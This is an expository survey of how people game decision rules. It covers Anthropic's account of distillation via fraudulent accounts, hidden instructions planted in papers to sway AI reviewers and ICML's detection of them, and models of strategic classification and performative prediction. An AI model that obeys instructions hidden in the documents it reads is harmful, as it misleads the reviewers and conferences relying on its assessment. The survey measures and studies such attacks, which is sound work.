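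Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to train their own models on the outputs. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and its terms forbid such use, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. The accounts faked the signals Anthropic uses to judge whether a customer is genuine and entitled to use the service.

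This averages about 670 exchanges per account, which would not necessarily look suspicious. Anthropic said it found the campaigns by looking for accounts that behaved alike. Some shared payment methods or sent requests in synchronised patterns, and many repeated variations of the same prompt. Anthropic then used IP addresses and other technical data to link the accounts to particular companies. Designers of recommender systems search for groups of fake profiles in a similar way.

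| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Main abilities it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic said it had built software to detect coordinated accounts and had begun sharing technical evidence with other AI companies. It also tightened identity checks for students, security researchers and start-ups, whose special access routes the resellers had often exploited. It was still developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training another model.

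Banning individual accounts had not stopped the copying, because the resellers replaced them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Stricter identity checks should make each replacement account more expensive, but Anthropic gave no figures on whether the copying declined.

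Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) rightly presented the accusation as Anthropic's claim. Anthropic competes with the three companies it accused, and it used the same announcement to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It described its methods but did not publish the account records that outsiders would need to check its conclusions. Anthropic's interests do not make the accusation false, but they are a reason to want independent confirmation, especially of which company was behind each account.

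### Why incidents are hard to count

Incident reports can establish that a manipulation happened and how it worked, but some are much easier to check than others. Anyone on Twitter could read Tay's posts, and anyone can still look for hidden text in the papers Lin listed. Microsoft quoted some of the prompts it found but withheld the companies' names, so its report is harder to check.

Estimating how often people attempt these manipulations is much harder. Lin described the 18 papers he found as a lower bound. A hidden instruction is useful while a paper is under review, and an author can delete it before posting the paper publicly. A search of public papers therefore mainly finds those whose authors forgot or did not bother to remove it.

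Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) looked for some of the deleted instructions in the source files of 2.7 million arXiv papers, which were all the papers with available source files up to the end of 2025. These files often contain comments, which are lines marked so that they do not appear in the finished document. The researchers confirmed nine papers with instructions to language models in their comments. That is one in 300,000, but this greatly understates the practice among recent papers, because most of the 2.7 million predate AI reviewers and the search could not find instructions that had been deleted completely.

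Conferences could better estimate how many papers contain hidden instructions by searching every submission, as the statistics blog urged. They could also learn whether the trick works by comparing reviews of papers with and without the instructions. ICML's "handful" from 2025 covers only accepted papers, so it is not enough to determine either.

Developers also choose which incidents to disclose. Microsoft could not have hidden Tay's posts, but a company that discovers manipulation of its product that the public hasn't noticed has little reason to announce it, particularly before fixing the problem. In 2017 boyd complained that outsiders had no way to report such faults privately and that technology companies paid attention only when journalists shamed them. As with search penalties and deleted reviews, the number of published incidents may therefore rise even if manipulation does not.

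ICML could calculate a rate for its reviewers because it had put the same kind of test in every paper. The 795 flagged reviews were about 1 percent of all reviews, but the rate must be higher among reviewers who had agreed to the ban, because the total includes reviews under Policy B, which allowed some use of language models. The test also missed some violations. In trials before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time. If the rate were exactly 80 percent, 795 detections would imply that reviewers had pasted in about 1,000 reviews unchanged, plus an unknown number they had reworded.

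## Models of people who respond to a published rule

Penalties, deleted reviews and incident reports concern gaming that somebody noticed. Researchers who build mathematical models instead assume a decision rule and the effort or money needed to game it, then calculate who would respond, how far they would go, and how accurate the rule would remain. Most of these models concern classifiers, which are decision rules that only accept or reject.

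### From spam filters to school admissions

These models began with spam filters, which spammers try to get past by rewriting their messages. *Adversarial Classification*, a 2004 paper by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, treated this contest as a game. Hardt and colleagues later described early models of this kind as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. That description fits spam fairly well but fits school admissions poorly, because a good college and a good student both gain when the college admits her.

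In 2011 Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer used a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. This suits a designer who publishes a rule that users can study. According to Hardt and colleagues, Brückner and Scheffer concentrated on one family of linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff. They also assumed that the burden on a user grows with the square of how far the user's features change. Hardt and colleagues kept the order of moves but allowed other measures of this burden. They also measured success across everyone the rule would judge, not just the sample used to build it.

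### The game and its payoffs

The game has one round:

1. The designer publishes a classifier $f$, which assigns 1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features.
2. A user with features $x$ sees the classifier and either keeps those features or changes them to $y$ at a cost of $c(x,y)$.
3. The designer applies the classifier to whatever features the user now has.

Let $h(x)$ be the correct decision for someone whose original features were $x$, and let $\Delta(x)$ be the features that person ends up with. The designer's payoff is the probability of a correct decision:

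$$\Pr[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))]$$

The user's payoff is the decision minus the cost, $f(y) - c(x,y)$.

The model treats every change as gaming because the correct decision depends on the original features. This is reasonable for unread books, but not for study that prepares a student. Other models allow for that kind of improvement.

A user whom the classifier would reject gets −1 by doing nothing. Paying $c$ to be accepted brings $1 - c$, which is better only if

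$$1 - c > -1, \quad \text{or} \quad c < 2$$

The 2 is the difference between the two labels. It corresponds to $V$, the value of a favourable decision, in the earlier comparison $pV > c$. The probability $p$ is 1 because the user knows the rule and can be sure that the change will work. Her best response is the choice that leaves her best off after subtracting its cost. She moves to the acceptable features that cost least to reach if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise stays put. Users whom the classifier already accepts have no reason to move.

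### Cutoffs of 60 and 70

Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with 60 or more are qualified. Each point applicants add lowers their payoff by 0.2, and being accepted raises it by 2, so they will add any number of points fewer than 10 if that gets them in.

A designer who overlooked gaming would set the cutoff at 60. Everyone between 50 and 60 would then raise their score to 60, and the designer would wrongly admit 10 percent of all applicants. With a cutoff of 70, only people who started above 60 could get in for less than 2, so the designer would no longer wrongly admit anyone.

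However, qualified applicants between 60 and 70 now have to pay for acceptance. Someone with a score of 69 pays 0.2 and someone with 61 pays 1.8, and the average is 1. Unqualified applicants between 50 and 60 paid the same average under the lower cutoff. The higher cutoff therefore shifts the expense of gaming from unqualified people to qualified ones without reducing the total. The higher cutoff is also accurate only because qualified people game it, since the designer would reject an honest applicant with a score of 65.

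### The social cost of accuracy

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, introduced a measure of this expense called social burden. It is the least that a qualified person must pay to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people:

$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{y:\, f(y)=1} c(x,y) \;\Big|\; x \text{ is qualified}\right]$$

At a cutoff of 70, a quarter of the qualified applicants spend an average of 1 and the rest spend nothing, so the burden, averaged over all of them, is 0.25. In general, a cutoff of $t$ between 60 and 100 imposes a burden of $(t-60)^2/400$.

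| Cutoff | Original scores that get in | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Above 50 | 10% | 0 |
| 65 | Above 55 | 5% | 0.06 |
| 70 | Above 60 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 75 | Above 65 | 5% | 0.56 |

Raising the cutoff from 60 to 65 removes half the errors and adds 0.06 to the burden on applicants. Raising it to 70 removes the other half but adds another 0.19, about three times as much. A designer who gave enough weight to that burden would therefore set the cutoff below 70.

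Milli and colleagues proved that this conflict holds for a broad class of costs. In their version, a higher score means a higher probability of being qualified, and acceptance is worth 1 instead of 2. Gaming lets extra people past any given cutoff, so a designer who starts from the cutoff that would be best without gaming can improve accuracy only by raising it. A higher cutoff increases the burden on qualified people.

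They make a broader claim in their abstract, that any increase in the designer's accuracy increases the burden. The last two rows of the table are a counterexample, since lowering the cutoff from 75 to 70 improves accuracy and reduces the burden. The theorem itself applies to improvements over the cutoff that would be best without gaming. When choosing between that cutoff and the most accurate one, the designer has to decide whose interests matter more.

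Milli and colleagues use disaster relief as an example. People in desperate need may find it very hard to change what an aid organisation's software records about them, which is a reason for a lenient rule. But the organisation has limited supplies, and false claims use them up. Milli and colleagues recommend an intermediate cutoff in such cases. They also suggest raising a cutoff gradually, because users need time to learn how to game a new rule.

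### When points cost one group more

Now suppose a second group of applicants is the same size and has the same spread of scores, but each point costs them 0.4, perhaps because they have less money or time for test preparation. They will add only up to 5 points, while members of the first group will add up to 10.

| Cutoff | Unqualified members of the first group admitted | Qualified members of the second group rejected |
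|---|---|---|
| 65 | 5% | 0% |
| 67 | 3% | 2% |
| 70 | 0% | 5% |

The percentages are shares of each group. A cutoff below 65 would admit unqualified people from both groups, and one above 70 would reject qualified people from both, so a designer aiming for accuracy would stay between the two. Every mistake in that range either favours the first group or harms the second.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proved that this happens generally when gaming the rule is harder for one group. Separate cutoffs of 70 and 65 would eliminate the errors, but the paper's model requires the designer to apply one rule to everyone, as is usual when the groups differ by race or sex.

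In the example, the overall error is 2.5 percent at every cutoff from 65 to 70. Hu and colleagues proved that when scores are evenly spread, the groups are equally large and costs rise linearly, a designer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one cutoff in the range over another. The choice still matters a great deal to applicants because it determines which group the mistakes affect.

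The second group's social burden is twice the first's at any cutoff, so the gap between them grows from 0.06 at a cutoff of 65 to 0.25 at 70. Milli and colleagues proved that such a gap never shrinks as the cutoff rises. They found that a gap can also arise when both groups face the same costs, if qualified members of one group tend to start with lower scores.

Milli and colleagues illustrated this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a higher cutoff would require a larger share of them to raise their scores, and by more points. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the size of the resulting burden depends on what it costs to gain a point, which the researchers had to assume.

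Subsidising the group with higher costs, an obvious remedy, can benefit the designer without making any applicant better off. Suppose the designer has set the cutoff at 65 and now offers to pay half of the second group's costs. Both groups then pay 0.2 a point, and the designer can eliminate every error by raising the cutoff to 70. A member of the second group with a score of 62 used to pay 1.2 for three points and now pays 1.6 for eight, even with the subsidy. Someone in that group with a score of 67 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.6. In the first group, unqualified people between 55 and 60 lose their places, and those between 60 and 70 pay more.

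Hu and colleagues proved that such cases exist, using an example in which the designer pays about 44 percent of the second group's costs. They did not claim that subsidies always do this. If the designer had started with a cutoff of 70 and kept it there, the same subsidy would have let in the qualified people that cutoff had been rejecting. The harm comes from raising the cutoff, so a designer can avoid it by committing not to.

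### Costs that make the best rule easy or hard to find

In the examples so far, the designer knew everyone's true qualification. Real designers have only a sample of past cases and must work out a rule from them. Hardt and colleagues proved that they can do this efficiently when costs are "separable", which means that the cost has the form

$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$$

In the simplest case, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same. As with the parents' books, users then pay for what they add but not for what they remove.

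With separable costs, users can be ranked by the most costly features they would adopt to be accepted. Any user who would adopt the least costly acceptable features gets in, so the designer loses nothing by replacing a complicated rule with a single cutoff on cost. To find that cutoff, the algorithm calculates the highest-cost features each person in the sample would adopt. It tries each of these costs as a cutoff, counts the errors on the sample, and chooses the cutoff with the fewest. In the example above, an applicant with a score of 60 would produce a candidate cutoff of 70.

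The theorem guarantees a result close to the best that any rule could achieve against gaming, but even the best result may be bad. If raising a score by one point reduced an applicant's payoff by only 0.02, reaching 100 would be worthwhile for almost everyone. No algorithm could then do better than rejecting every applicant, including the 40 percent who are qualified.

In other models, the effort needed to change a feature does not rank users along a single scale. Suppose a college considers accepting anyone with a debating prize. Some good students could easily win one, but so could some weak students. A different but overlapping mix of students could easily earn a swimming certificate. The college has to consider combinations of such features, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as features are added.

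Hardt and colleagues proved that finding the best rule for general costs of changing features is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method would also solve a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Their proof uses only two costs: 1.5, which is low enough that a rejected user would make the change, and 2.5, which is too high. They arranged these costs so that finding the best rule also solves a standard logic puzzle, which involves picking one statement from each of many groups without picking two that contradict each other. Finding the best rule remains hard even if the designer knows the correct decision for everyone.

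A natural shortcut is to start with some rule and change one decision at a time as long as accuracy improves. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that even finding a rule that no single change can improve is hard in general. An efficient method for finding one would also solve a large class of other local search problems that have no known efficient method.

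Both hardness results concern the worst case, and the costs facing actual borrowers or sellers may not have such an awkward structure. Hardt and colleagues' proof rules out only very close approximations in large populations, so it leaves open whether a designer could efficiently get within, say, one percentage point of the best accuracy.

### A test on review spam

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 "tips", short comments about places on the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of which were labelled as spam. They used 15 features of each tip and its author, and roughly estimated how much of a burden it would be for a spammer to change each one. They rated adding words as a small burden because it is easy, and removing a web address as ten times greater because a spammer who wants people to visit a site loses income without the link.

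They compared the algorithm with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that does not account for gaming, by simulating spammers who changed their tips to get past each one. To keep the comparison fair, they let the spammers' true costs differ from the costs assumed in building the algorithm, and they varied the amount of gaming. Their algorithm was more accurate even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were substantially wrong. A hybrid that used the standard classifier's output as an additional feature often did better still.

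The test is good evidence that a designer doesn't need to know costs exactly. But the spammers were simulated, and they always chose the best response to a classifier they fully understood. Real spammers might misunderstand the classifier or never study it, so the comparison cannot show how much the algorithm would help against them.

### People who respond imperfectly

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that these assumptions about users are a poor basis for designing rules. Hardt co-authored the original game, so the paper partly criticizes his own earlier work.

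Jagadeesan and colleagues' first argument is that the model predicts a pattern often missing from real data. With a cutoff of 70, everyone between 60 and 70 should move to exactly 70, so a tenth of all applicants would have that score and nobody would have a score just below it. They point out that American credit scores from 2003 showed no jump at 620, a cutoff lenders commonly used at the time for their better loans. Yelp rounds restaurants' average ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to push an average just past a rounding point, but an earlier study had found no significant jump at those points either.

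The credit data are a weak test of the model, since lenders used various cutoffs and considered other information. Yelp's rounding is the same for every restaurant, but an owner who buys a few reviews cannot control the average precisely. The clearest support comes from New York's high school exit exams. Scores bunched just above the pass marks when teachers could adjust them during grading, and the bunching disappeared after reforms largely stopped this. The teachers knew the rule and could control the scores exactly. Few other users have both that knowledge and that control, and participants in a field experiment in Kenya responded erratically even when researchers told them the rule.

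The second argument concerns stability. A rule is stable if a designer who examines the data it produces finds no reason to change it. If every applicant games perfectly, the cutoff of 70 is stable, because everyone who reaches it is qualified. But if a tenth of applicants never change their scores, the designer sees some people between 60 and 70, all of them qualified, and lowers the cutoff to 60 to admit them. Unqualified people then start raising their scores to 60, which gives the designer a reason to raise the cutoff again. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, for rules based on a single score, no stable cutoff exists if any randomly chosen fraction of people ignore the rule while everyone else responds perfectly.

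Their third argument is that the standard model makes designers too strict. They allowed any behaviour in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and a lower cutoff never causes anyone to be rejected. Under mild technical conditions, perfect gaming leads to the highest cutoff of all these behaviours, and therefore the greatest social burden.

How much this matters depends on how many people respond. If a fraction $p$ of applicants in the example never game, a cutoff of 60 wrongly admits $10(1-p)$ percent of all applicants, and a cutoff of 70 wrongly rejects $10p$ percent. The higher cutoff is more accurate as long as more than half of the applicants game. When $p$ is one tenth, it wrongly rejects only 1 percent of applicants, all of them qualified people who did not inflate their scores. If nobody games, it wrongly rejects 10 percent, the same error rate that a cutoff of 60 produces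 when everyone games.

As an alternative, Jagadeesan and colleagues proposed a "noisy response" model, in which each person responds perfectly to a slightly mistaken idea of the rule. Suppose the real cutoff is 70. An applicant with 64 who believes it is 68 raises her score by four points, at a cost of 0.8, and still fails. Another with 62 believes it is 73, decides that 11 points would cost too much, and does not try, although reaching 70 would have cost her only 1.6. Some people overshoot the cutoff and others fall short, which smooths out the jump at the cutoff and the gap below it.

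In this model, rules that are at least locally stable exist even when some people never respond. Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated 100,000 people and found that the best cutoff and the social burden both fell as people's ideas of the rule became less accurate. They did not fit the model to real users' behaviour, so the simulation supports a more lenient cutoff in principle, but a lender or college cannot use it to decide how lenient to be. To help set the cutoff, the researchers suggest surveying a random sample of users about what they think the rule is. This would avoid harming people by trying out bad rules on them, but users who realised their answers could affect the cutoff would have a reason to game the survey too.

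## Models of real improvement and of tricks

The models described so far treat every response to a rule as gaming. But a student who learns what an exam covers may respond by studying, and a video maker who wants more viewers can make a better video instead of writing a misleading title. A rule whose results nobody could influence would stop the tricks, but it would also remove the reward for improving.

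Many responses fall between real improvement and tricks. Daniel Koretz, who writes about educational testing, distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of testing want three of them: teaching more, working harder and working more effectively. Cheating is at the other extreme, and practices such as coaching are in between.

### When a rule rewards studying

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a user who divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. Each activity raises one or more signals at a known rate. The designer sees the signals but not the effort behind them, and decides how much each signal counts.

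Their example is a class with a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to a student's test score and 2 to her homework score, while an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score and nothing to homework. If the test makes up a share $w$ of the grade, an hour of each adds

$$\text{studying: } 2w + 2(1-w) = 2 \qquad \text{cheating: } 3w$$

A student therefore gains more from cheating than from studying if the test counts for more than two thirds of the grade. The teacher can make studying the better choice by lowering the test's share below two thirds, even without catching any cheaters.

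The share can also be too low. In the full example, the student can copy homework answers from the internet, which adds 3 points per hour to the homework score and nothing to the test score.

| Test's share of grade | Gain from an hour of studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.6 | **2.4** |
| 50% | **2** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 2 | **2.4** | 0.6 |

Studying raises each score more slowly than cheating or copying does, but it raises both at once. To match an hour of studying, the student would have to spend 40 minutes cheating and 40 minutes copying. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, she could match it in 48 minutes, and no choice of weights would make her study.

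Kleinberg and Raghavan studied rules under which higher signals never hurt the user. They proved that no such rule can induce the desired effort if users can replace it with less effort of other kinds. If users can't, a weighted sum of the signals can induce it. Diminishing returns to effort change which weights work, but not whether suitable weights exist.

A designer should look for signals that all rise when quality really improves, but that each trick raises only one at a time. Better food brings a restaurant both good reviews and visitors, while a restaurant faking them has to buy reviews and separately pay people to check in. Adding a signal helps less if one trick can raise several of them. For example, reviewers paid by Amazon sellers raised both a product's sales and its rating.

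Repeated tests can also favour honest effort. In the model that Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, proposed, users move up or down a level after each test. Cheating helps with one test, whereas some of what a user learns is still useful for the next. Let $c^+$ be the cost of a unit of real improvement, $\gamma$ the share of skill that lasts until the next test, and $\beta$ the weight a user gives to the next period compared with the present one. The effective cost of improvement is then

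$$(1-\beta\gamma)\,c^+$$

If the effective cost of improvement exceeds the cost of cheating, users never improve, however the designer arranges the tests. Suppose a unit of improvement costs 10 and a unit of cheating costs 4. With $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both at 0.9, the effective cost of improvement is 1.9, so the designer can get users to improve. If only half of the skill lasts, the effective cost is 5.5 and the designer cannot.

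A test's difficulty also affects how users respond to it. At some pass marks, a user who is just short of the mark will study, one who is further away will cheat, and one who is very far away will give up. Huang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a series of increasingly difficult tests can lead a user to any level of skill through honest effort alone.

### Why the designer needs to know causes

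In both models, the designer knows which activities produce real quality. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, examined what it takes to find out. They define the improvement that a rule $f$ induces as the average change in the true outcome $Y$ when users respond to the rule:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after users respond to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ before}]$$

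A rule counts as encouraging improvement if the result is positive, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. Because the result is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if most users game it, provided the others improve enough.

Suppose a software company notices that its best engineers contributed to open-source projects. Contributing may have made them better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more. The company's past data could look the same either way, but rewarding applicants for contributing makes them more skilled only if contributing builds skill.

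Miller and colleagues proved that a designer cannot avoid this problem. Suppose a method always finds a rule that encourages improvement, or reports failure if none exists. The company could apply it with skill as the outcome and allow applicants to change only their contributions. If the method found a rule, contributions must affect skill, and if it reported failure, skill must affect contributions. Repeating this for every pair of directly linked traits would show which trait in each pair causes the other, something past data generally cannot show. (The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect.) Any method that reliably produces improvement must therefore contain causal knowledge, even if its designer did not set out to acquire it. The task is still possible, because designers can run experiments.

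To encourage real improvement, designers need to do more than avoid signals that do not cause the outcome. A test score doesn't cause skill, but a test can still lead people to practise if practice makes the score easier to raise. If practice instead competes with test tricks for the same time, rewarding the score can reduce both practice and skill. The same rule can have opposite effects, depending on the time and effort that practice and tricks require.

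The argument also applies to the three researchers' earlier work on social burden. There they assumed that changes that make a person more qualified cost more than changes that do not, and estimating such costs from data requires knowing what causes what.

### Learning causes from how people respond

Users' responses can supply some of this knowledge. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) imagine a university whose records show that high school grades and the make of car the parents drive to the visit day both predict a student's success. Only grades affect success.

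Suppose the grade and car signals are on the same scale and have always matched. A rule that uses only grades and one that gives half the weight to cars make identical predictions. If the university adopts the second rule, families may rent better cars. An applicant who raises the car signal by 10 points gets a predicted score 5 points higher but does no better at university. When the university retrains its rule on the new data, only a rule that ignores cars fits both the old students and the new ones.

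Bechavod and colleagues proved that repeated retraining with ordinary regression recovers the true weight of every signal that enough people have changed. The designer doesn't need to know in advance how hard the changes are to make.

Designers cannot learn from the data how much a signal matters if nobody changes it. Suppose two signals have true weights of 1 and 2, but the first rule favours the weaker one, so everybody works on that. The data then contain no information about the stronger signal, and a common way of choosing between equally good fits gives it a weight of zero. As a result, nobody ever works on the stronger signal, although it is worth twice as much.

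The researchers' remedy is to give untested signals a large weight so that people try changing them. They rejected a simpler experiment, scoring people on one signal at a time, because a bank would not want to ignore most of what it knows about applicants. But their remedy has a similar drawback, since a university might have to reward applicants heavily for having expensive cars to learn that the cars don't matter.

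The result also does not cover outright deception. Forged transcripts raise recorded grades without any learning, so enough of them would make grades look useless. It also requires the designer to observe everyone's outcome, but a university never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

### Choosing a cutoff when some improvement is real

In the earlier cutoff example, applicants needed 60 points to be qualified, but the best cutoff was 70 because they would fake up to 10 more to get in. If some of each added point reflects real improvement, the designer can set a lower cutoff without making errors:

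| Share of each added point that is real | Lowest cutoff without errors | Applicants who become qualified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0% |
| Half | 65 | 5% |
| All | 60 | 10% |

A cutoff of 70 produces no errors in these cases, but it never leads an unqualified applicant to become qualified. A designer who assumes that everybody is gaming can therefore miss the chance to encourage improvement and see no loss of accuracy.

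In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) studied a more general version in which a higher score means a higher probability of being qualified. They proved that, for a single score, the most accurate cutoff lies between the one that ignores users' responses and the one that treats every response as gaming. They also found that the stricter of these two cutoffs is the better substitute if a designer has to use one of them.

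They assume, however, that the relationship between signals and outcomes in past data still holds after people change their signals. This may be reasonable for coursework, but for the admissions office that counts books, it would mean that owning more books makes a child a better student even if nobody reads them. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption suits real skills and credentials better than mere signals, but a designer needs causal knowledge to tell the two apart.

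### Clickbait and quality

In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier modelled creators on video or social media platforms who compete for engagement, such as clicks or viewing time, by investing in both quality and tricks such as clickbait. They found that content with more tricks also tends to have higher quality.

A simplified example with one creator shows how this can happen. Suppose a video of quality $q$ with $s$ units of tricks gives a viewer a benefit of $1+q-s$. The viewer leaves if the benefit is negative, and otherwise produces engagement of $q+s$. The creator has 2 units of effort, and each unit of quality takes 1. The amount of effort that tricks take determines what maximises engagement:

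| Effort per unit of tricks | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Viewer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 1.51 | 2.02 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3 |

In the first three rows, the creator uses as many tricks as the viewer will tolerate. Adding more would drive the viewer away unless quality rose too. As tricks take more effort, the creator uses fewer and needs less quality to make up for them. This matches another finding in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, that the average quality of what people consume can fall when tricks take more effort. A platform that makes clickbait only slightly harder could therefore end up with worse videos.

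Now suppose the platform recommends videos at random. The creator gains nothing from effort and makes a basic video with no tricks, which gives the viewer a benefit of 1. Ranking by engagement gives the viewer a benefit of 0 as long as tricks take less effort than quality. Random recommendations are better for the viewer here only because even a basic video is worth watching.

The three researchers found that in their model, too, engagement ranking can serve users worse than random recommendations. They also report that ranking by quality would produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. The simplified example does not reproduce this second result, possibly because it leaves out competition between creators.

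The researchers confirmed the link between tricks and quality in a Twitter dataset. This supports the model's prediction but not necessarily its explanation, since ambitious users may work harder at both.

### Publishers who rewrite pages to outrank each other

Website owners also respond to each other. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) models publishers who want to rank first but prefer to keep their pages close to the original versions. Suppose first place is worth $100 to each of two publishers with identical pages, and rewriting a page to match exactly what searchers want costs $80. The cost grows with the square of the change, so going a tenth of the way costs 80 cents and going halfway costs $20.

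If the search engine always puts the closest match first, the publishers never settle:

1. One publisher changes its page slightly and takes first place for less than a dollar.
2. The other goes slightly further, and they continue to overtake each other until one page matches the query exactly.
3. The publisher that has fallen behind could match it too, but would pay $80 for an equal chance at $100, worth $50. It goes back to its original page instead.
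4. The leader can now undo most of its changes and still rank first, so the contest starts again.

If a complete rewrite cost less than $50, both publishers could settle on a perfect match.

Madmon and colleagues proved that a linear ranking rule always lets the publishers settle. Under this rule, a page's chance of ranking first rises in proportion to how much closer it is to the query than its competitors are on average. What a publisher gains from changing its page therefore does not depend on what the others do. In the example, each publisher moves about 38 percent of the way towards the perfect page and stops.

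The linear rule is stable, but with ten publishers it gives even a perfect page at most a 20 percent chance of ranking first. A compromise called softmax favours closer pages more strongly while keeping some randomness. It can produce endless cycles, but in simulations it nearly always settled and, with suitable settings, served searchers better than always ranking the closest page first.

*On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2024), by the same team, extends the guarantee to publishers who learn from experience. In its model, each page gets a score based on its distance from the query, and its chance of ranking first is its share of the total score. The publishers' average pages approach a stable state if the score falls at a constant or increasing rate as distance grows, and if each publisher does about as well in the long run as it could have done with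 the best single page. Individual pages may keep changing.

A search engine can also keep its usual ranking and add fixed pages of its own. *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz, 2025) models publishers who divide a page of fixed length among several queries. Suppose two publishers compete for four queries, and each splits its page evenly between two that the other ignores. Either could take a query from its rival with 51 percent of its page and keep its own two with a few words each. If the added pages devote just over a quarter of a page to every query, this no longer works, because keeping the two queries would take more than half a page. The paper proves that the search engine never needs more added pages than there are publishers.

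A stable state is not necessarily good. These models measure relevance by a page's distance from the query, so they cannot distinguish a page that has become more useful from one that only looks more relevant to the search engine.

### What survives when costs are unknown

Designers rarely know exactly how much effort a change takes users, and the effort differs from person to person. A rough estimate is enough for some results. In the classroom example, equal weights make studying the best choice as long as cheating and copying each add less than 4 points an hour. But a student who gains only 1 point on each score from an hour of studying would do better by cheating at 3 points an hour, and no other weights would make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan left the case where a designer must learn how much effort users need to future work. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles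 in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends their approach to users who may not fully understand the rule or how their features affect one another.

The results on cutoffs hold only in part. A designer who knows that some improvement is real has reason to consider a cutoff below the strictest one, but needs to know users' costs to work out how far to lower it. The tests Huang and colleagues propose also depend on how patient users are and how long their skills last. If the designer sets a pass mark too high, users who would have studied may cheat instead.

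Miller and colleagues' causal argument holds even if the designer knows every cost, so not knowing the costs only makes the task harder. Bechavod and colleagues' result also holds when costs are unknown, because the designer learns from users' responses, provided that the changes are real.

Under linear ranking, pages also settle whatever it costs publishers to rewrite them, although the costs determine what the final pages look like. The search engine can also add fixed pages without knowing the costs, but it has to know how many publishers are competing and for how many queries.

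A platform that ranks by engagement is in a worse position. In the clickbait example, raising the effort per unit of tricks from 0.99 to 1.01 barely changes engagement but increases the viewer's benefit from 0 to 3, so a platform that knew only its engagement figures could not tell whether the viewer was benefiting.

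## Models of retraining and secrecy

Companies that rank or score people commonly respond to gaming by retraining their decision rule and keeping it secret. Retraining means fitting the rule again on data that people produced under the previous one. Mathematical models suggest that either response can leave a company worse off than before.

### When retraining settles down

A prediction can change what it predicts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. In its framework, the data depend on the rule in force, partly because people game the rule.

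Suppose an online shop gives a badge to sellers whose monthly reviews reach a benchmark, and resets the benchmark each month to the previous month's average. The average seller gets 10 genuine reviews and buys $s$ fake ones for every review in the current benchmark. The next benchmark is then

$$b_{\text{next}} = 10 + s \cdot b_{\text{now}}$$

| Month | Benchmark if $s = 0.5$ | Benchmark if $s = 1.2$ |
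|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 11 | 19.99 | 321.5 |

With $s = 0.5$, each retraining halves the benchmark's distance from 20. The benchmark stops changing at 20, because sellers then respond by getting 20 reviews on average. With $s = 1.2$, each increase is larger than the last, and the benchmark grows without limit. Real sellers would eventually run out of money, but retraining alone would not stop the growth.

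Sellers still game a benchmark after it has settled. At a benchmark of 20, half of the reviews are fake. Retraining has made the benchmark an accurate forecast of how many reviews sellers will have, but it matched the number of genuine reviews only in the first month.

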